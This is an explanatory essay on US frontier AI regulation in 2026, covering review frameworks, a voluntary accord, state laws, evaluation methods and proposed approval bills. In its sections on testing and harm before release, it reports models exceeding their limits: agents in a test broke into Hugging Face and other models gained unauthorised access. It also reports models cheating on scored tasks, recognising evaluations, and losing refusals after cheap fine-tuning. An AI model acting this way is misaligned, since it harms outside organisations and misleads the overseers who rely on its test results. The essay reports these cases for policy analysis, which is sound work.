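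On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

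The department withdrew its order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said in a post that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

This did not contradict the order of 2 June, because the export powers came from a different law. But after the episode, a developer could hardly treat the government's review as optional, and could not assume that passing it would offer protection. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting officials to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Some bills in Congress would create such a process.

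### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, and an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that they finished on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the leading AI companies had still not seen the details on 4 August, shortly before a White House briefing.

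CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had not published the framework. Nobody has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, but the public has no general way to find out which models officials have examined. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing.

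*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) reports, citing leaks to Axios, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open ones. If so, it leaves out the models that are hardest to correct. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall an open one after people have downloaded it. The exemption is less dangerous for now because open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

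Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it does for medical benchmarks, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens after a bad result. China publishes its list of risks and its passing scores and keeps only the officials' own questions secret.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Officials had mostly left developers of open models out of the preview. A large company that has attended the briefings can plan a launch around the review, while a smaller one must decide whether to volunteer for a process it has not seen.

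### The accord of 29 September

The White House's next step relied on the companies to check themselves. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

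- **Controls:** the company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from breaking into computer systems.
- **Internal team:** its staff check that these controls work.
- **Outside auditor:** an independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- **Board committee:** independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

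The accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies during training. However, it is voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name an official auditor or a common test method. The company chooses the auditor. Unlike a failed conformity assessment in the EU, a bad report does not prevent a release.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move towards "self-policing", in the opposite direction from the June order. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. An injured person might therefore cite the accord in court as evidence that a developer should have hired an auditor.

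On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. So the auditors may start work a month before the standards are due.

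### What state laws require

State laws do impose binding duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a major cyberattack. They must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of their risk assessment, by the time they release it.

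New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the act also creates an AI transparency office in the state government. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits as well as planning and disclosure.

None of these laws requires a state official to approve a model. A company can publish its California report on the day it releases the model. It also chooses the level of danger at which its plan requires more safeguards. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its plan, which discourages companies from making promises they won't keep but may also encourage them to promise less.

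### Testing by danger

GPT-6 Astra can write software, answer medical questions and do mathematics, and no list of intended uses would cover everything people ask of it. OpenAI instead tests its models for a few kinds of severe danger and compares the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability that require further safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for each danger, roughly as follows.

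| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training to create a known threat | Helps experts create a new and highly dangerous threat, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or removes other limits on large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits serious flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
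| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes it several times faster for months |

Under that framework, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage while still inside the company.

This method takes much less work than testing every use. If a model cannot help anybody build a biological weapon, testers don't need to know whether the user is a student, a novelist or a chemist. If it can, they have to check whether the safeguards stop dangerous users without blocking legitimate ones. The use then matters again, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask the model to find the same flaw in a program.

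OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first for any of its models (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing the model two days later. The version for general users refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. This arrangement resembles the sale of a restricted-use pesticide, except that OpenAI, not a regulator, rated the product and set the conditions for access.

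The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It reported on 28 September that, in simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. No real systems were at risk, and the result does not show how the public version behaves with its safeguards on. A test of ability alone could miss this danger, because two models that are equally good at hacking may differ in how reliably they stay within their instructions.

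The next model had the same weakness. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it had been given. OpenAI made this decision itself, and no American law would have required it to withhold the model for failing those tests.

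### Why the tests can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model's ability by trying too few times. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in one attempt out of 100. Testers who make ten attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, but an attacker who makes 500 is almost certain to see it succeed at least once. Better instructions or tools may also raise the success rate after the tests are over.

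Cheating can distort the results in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software and research tasks and records how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had sometimes cheated to get a passing score, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

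The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, partly because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success fall by 40% each time task length doubles, and a model completes half of all 11-hour tasks without cheating. If it also passes most of the others by cheating, so that its recorded success rate is 90%, its odds rise from 1 to 9. If cheating raises the odds by the same factor at every task length, the estimated horizon rises about twentyfold, from 11 hours to more than 200.

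METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks don't measure such long horizons well. A law that required extra safeguards above 24 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under only two of the three estimates, so it would also have to define cheating. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not done the assigned work but may have shown another ability that matters for safety.

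A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study does not show that models behaved better in tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer among the most capable models.

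If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, testers could greatly underestimate how often it breaks its limits in real use. Suppose it breaks them in one of every 100 real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, it would break its limits about three times in 3,000 tests. Testers would estimate a rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the real rate, and more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that estimate.

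### Harm before release

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

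The damage happened during a safety test, before anyone could have bought the product, so a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would have taken effect too late. The 30 days of government access in the June order might not have helped either, since a developer can run its own tests long before it plans a release. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before the first trial on people, but no federal law requires anything similar of an AI developer before it tests a model that might escape.

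Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar failures. Meta disclosed one incident, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The accord's promise to prevent unintended hacking during training addresses this danger, but the companies decide how to keep it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, government powers to investigate, and more information about how developers use their models internally.

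California's reporting rule might not have covered the break-in. It generally requires a report of a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

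## Proposals to require approval of frontier AI models

Proposals for government approval of AI are older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before they could be sold. A maker would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the maker had taken adequate steps against misuse. This test comes from drug law, and it suits software with a single use, such as driving a car, better than a model that writes code, poems and medical advice.

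At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, three witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license AI above a certain level of ability and could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh risks and benefits (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell). Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

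Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the hearing, published a framework that September under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. In December, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which took the FDA's oversight of medical products as its model. They recommended that developers carry the burden of proving safety and that industry fees help fund the regulator.

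### A certification scheme based on aircraft

Salvador's *Certified Safe* set out how approval could work for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its template is the FAA's type certification of aircraft, but the regulator would step in before the product existed:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
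2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile, it lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions for release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

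The forecast in the first step gives officials an early warning. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 45%. The regulator then has reason to doubt the developer's other forecasts and could demand better security before training continues. Under a rule that applied only at release, officials might not learn of the error until the finished model was running inside the company.

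The deployment card could also partly address the problem of a model having several uses. It might let a developer offer a model through its own servers, with filters against hacking requests, but forbid it to publish the weights. The card would then limit how people access the model instead of listing permitted uses, much as an aircraft's flight manual limits speed and weight but not the purpose of the trip.

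Salvador acknowledges that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements and to find reliable experiments for each. The paper cites American aviation's very low death rate as evidence that certification works. But the FAA learned from decades of crashes what to require, and developers of frontier AI have no comparable record. Salvador also warns that a company might use an unapproved model internally, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

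### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for approval?

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell asked what conditions a product and its industry must meet for approval to work. They took no position on whether approval is the best system even for drugs, and they warned that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. In 2026, AI meets some of their conditions much better than others.

A regulator must be able to identify the product, which for a drug is mainly the molecule. A trained model is a file of numbers, so officials with access can check whether a company is using the file they tested. But the file is only part of the product, as with medical devices built on AI, because what the model can do also depends on its tools and on how long it is allowed to work on a problem.

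Identifying the firms is easier, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be more feasible in an industry with few firms. If six developers each released five important versions a year, and each review took 60 days, the regulator would be conducting about five reviews at a time. It could not give the same attention to every firm that modifies these models or builds products on them.

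Frontier AI falls furthest short on measuring risk. FDA reviewers know that drugs can damage the liver, they have good ways to measure the damage, and trials are often large enough to show how common it is. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability, although METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the result can depend on the scoring. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will escape its developer's control and kill many people. Carpenter and Ezell call uncertainty of this kind Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

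The regulator also needs to know which tests a company has run. A drug trial involves hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians, and the company needs permission to begin, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and submits only the best result, the chance of having a pass to submit rises to about 89%. Officials could prevent this by choosing the tests themselves or seeing every result.

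Development is also hard to observe, because outsiders can see a large data centre but cannot easily tell what its computers are doing. A company that makes an unapproved drug will struggle to sell it widely, partly because insurers won't pay for it, but an AI developer can profit from an unapproved model without selling it, by using it to write its own software or help with research. The Hugging Face break-in showed that such a model can also harm outsiders.

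A regulator could enforce a ban on a closed model, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June showed, but not on an open model that people have already downloaded. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next drug. Leading AI developers replace their models even faster than drug companies replace drugs, which should give them a similar incentive.

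### When a changed model becomes a new product

An approved drug's molecule stays the same, but developers often change a model after release, and even a little extra training can matter. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues spent less than 20 cents further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and the model then answered harmful requests it had previously refused. That model is now old, but the experiment shows why the amount of computing used in a modification is a poor measure of its danger. The EU normally counts a modified model as new only if the modification used at least a third of the original computing, so its rule would miss a change like this.

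Tools can have a similar effect. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks by itself and 40% once it can run programs and correct its mistakes. The model itself has not changed, but tests of the model alone would badly understate the danger of the product on sale.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the law by splitting one large training run into several. Read literally, the bill could also cover a small firm that slightly modifies someone else's very large open model. Its heavier duties would not apply to such a firm, because they depend on revenue and spending.

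The bill also requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is somewhat circular, since a developer may not know whether a change calls for an assessment until it has done one. The bill gives officials 180 days to write clearer criteria. One possible rule would require a fixed set of tests after every change and a full review if the scores got noticeably worse, though this would catch only the dangers the tests cover.

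### What the bills would require

Most American proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but few would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | What the developer must show | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The Department of Energy | That it has cooperated with the testing | Refusal to take part |
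| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The same, with heavier duties for larger companies | The developer; for the largest, also a licensed outside body | That its safeguards make the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk | An order by the Commerce Secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | The largest developers | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Test results, a safety plan and public reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
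| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Developers of powerful models that Commerce would define | The NSA | That it has followed the NSA's recommendations | Ignoring those recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets federal safety standards | A decision by the Commerce Secretary that the model is unacceptably dangerous |
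| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Enough to win approval | Lack of approval |
| Senate text (reported September 2026) | AI companies | Not settled | That it has met a duty of care | A federal power to block unsafe models |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is milder than their 2023 licensing framework. A developer that released a model without taking part in the tests would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part could release a model even if the results were alarming.

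The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure and outside checks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report when they release a model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also have a safety plan and an annual audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending need an outside assessment.

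If the outside body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, though the Secretary can renew the final order after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Missing evidence therefore favours the developer, whereas in drug approval it counts against the manufacturer.

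The outside body judges safeguards by weighing benefits against risk, as the EPA does with pesticides. If a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, the safeguards would be adequate with a 1% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected cost is $10 billion a year. At a 10% chance, the expected cost would rise to $100 billion and the safeguards would be inadequate. But the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The method also allows a more useful model to pose a greater risk, even if the disaster would harm people who never used it.

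Another weakness of the computing threshold is that officials may raise it but not lower it. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the law would no longer cover new models with that ability.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let officials stop a model only in an emergency. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. This would protect developers from another sudden order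 like the one Anthropic received in June, but officials would need strong evidence of a coming disaster.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before release, could extend that by another 30, and would examine the model again after a substantial modification. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law worked similarly, except that the FDA's reviewer could restart the review period, as she did with thalidomide.

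Of these proposals, only the MONITOR Act clearly requires approval before every covered release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) nevertheless rates the SAFE AI Act as stronger. Under that act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' abilities and require people to oversee AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately.

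The Senate text is the hardest to classify. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and federal rules that would override state AI laws. Courts normally apply a duty of care after an injury. A power to block models amounts to an approval requirement only if developers have to wait while officials decide whether to use it.

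Some members of Congress want to license AI companies as well as their models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years, and Congress would decide whether to charter companies worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, but the proposal does not define "AI company". Banks need charters partly because inspectors cannot review every loan, and the same reasoning could apply to a developer that changes its models every week.

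### Congress in November and December 2026

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice.

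Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Nine days later, two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act's sponsors released a discussion draft by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

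Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was meanwhile revising the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The revision described in her 19 November summary would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her, had not agreed to the changes.

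None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that fail to pass before this Congress ends in January will have to start again. Despite their majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires in the Senate. President Trump has objected to anything that might hold back the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

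Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that their proposals range from federal standards with independent audits to bank-style charters. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and suspend advanced AI development until regulators write safety requirements, and he plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A law that requires only reports and audits is probably more likely to pass than one that requires approval.

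### Regulate uses or models?

The case for regulating uses, as Montgomery proposed in 2023, is that harm usually depends on how people use a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters may be better able to stop the theft. The EU's AI Act applies similar reasoning by requiring a recruitment firm, not the chatbot's developer, to test a hiring tool.

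Some dangers can arise in almost any use, and the firms that deploy a model are unlikely to detect them. Suppose a model tries to get around its user's controls once in every million tasks, and 1,000 firms each give it 10,000 tasks a year. It would make about ten attempts a year, but each firm would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one, and might dismiss it as a fault. The developer is much better placed to find the pattern, because it can test the model millions of times and may be able to monitor all its customers' use.

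Rules on use also work badly against people who intend to break them. A recruitment firm can report how it uses a chatbot, but someone planning a biological attack will not. The attack is already illegal, and a developer can make it harder only by withholding dangerous help from everyone who might misuse it.

Supporters of use rules can reply that a model's advice is only one step in such an attack. The attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, so the government could control those instead. Controlling the materials will leave a serious gap if the advice supplies the hardest step, but restricting the model may achieve little if laboratory skill remains the main obstacle. Regulators therefore need tests that measure how much a model helps people in practice, not just whether it answers biology questions correctly.

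The FRONTIER Act takes a mixed approach. Its federal duties concern weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and loss of control, while states could still regulate particular uses. This division is sensible, but it leaves out some large harms. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if *a single incident* could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 1,000 people in separate conversations, the deaths would probably not count. Nobody would have had to test the chatbot for that danger unless a law on medical uses covered it.

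### Capture, delay, speech and open models

Critics fear that large companies would shape an approval system to keep out competitors. The small number of firms, which Carpenter and Ezell say makes approval practical, also makes it easier for those firms to influence the regulator. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

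The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare new companies the heaviest duties. Its outside assessors would have to show that they were independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified lacked adequate safeguards. But the developer would still choose and hire its assessor, and might prefer a lenient one. A regulator could reduce the incentive for leniency by assigning assessors and paying them from a common fee. Companies can also influence their auditors when approval isn't required, because the White House accord lets them choose their own.

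Delay is a serious objection because models become outdated quickly. If a model leads the market for six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time. Hospitals and software companies might also have to wait for a tool that could find flaws in their systems. At the earlier figure of $50 billion a year in benefits, a 60-day delay would cost at most about $8 billion. To justify that cost, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 0.8 percentage points. The actual cost is probably lower, because the developer can run many tests during training and trusted users can have access during the review. But even a short delay might not be worthwhile for a model with no serious new abilities.

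The objection about speech has more legal force in the United States than in most countries. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, holding that a censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. If judges applied the same rule to AI, a law that made developers prove safety would be hard to defend. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it requires the Secretary to justify each order.

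Supporters of approval can answer that testing whether a model can break into a power station has nothing to do with its opinions. This answer is good for a short list of physical and digital dangers, but it would be much weaker if officials could also test for "misinformation" or political bias, as the Chinese filing system shows. Even a narrow law would let officials pressure a company they disliked, so it would need published standards, written reasons and quick appeals.

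Open models are the hardest case for an approval law because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A strict law might therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they can inspect, adapt and run without depending on a large developer.

A regulator could avoid a general ban on open models by testing each one in the state an attacker could put it in, with its safeguards removed and good tools added. A model that still lacked dangerous abilities could be sold or given away. One that had them would have to stay closed, even if a closed model with the same abilities could win approval because its developer controlled access. This would treat the two kinds of model differently for a good reason, but it would work only if other countries did something similar. An American law can punish a developer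 that does business in the United States, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company has put online.
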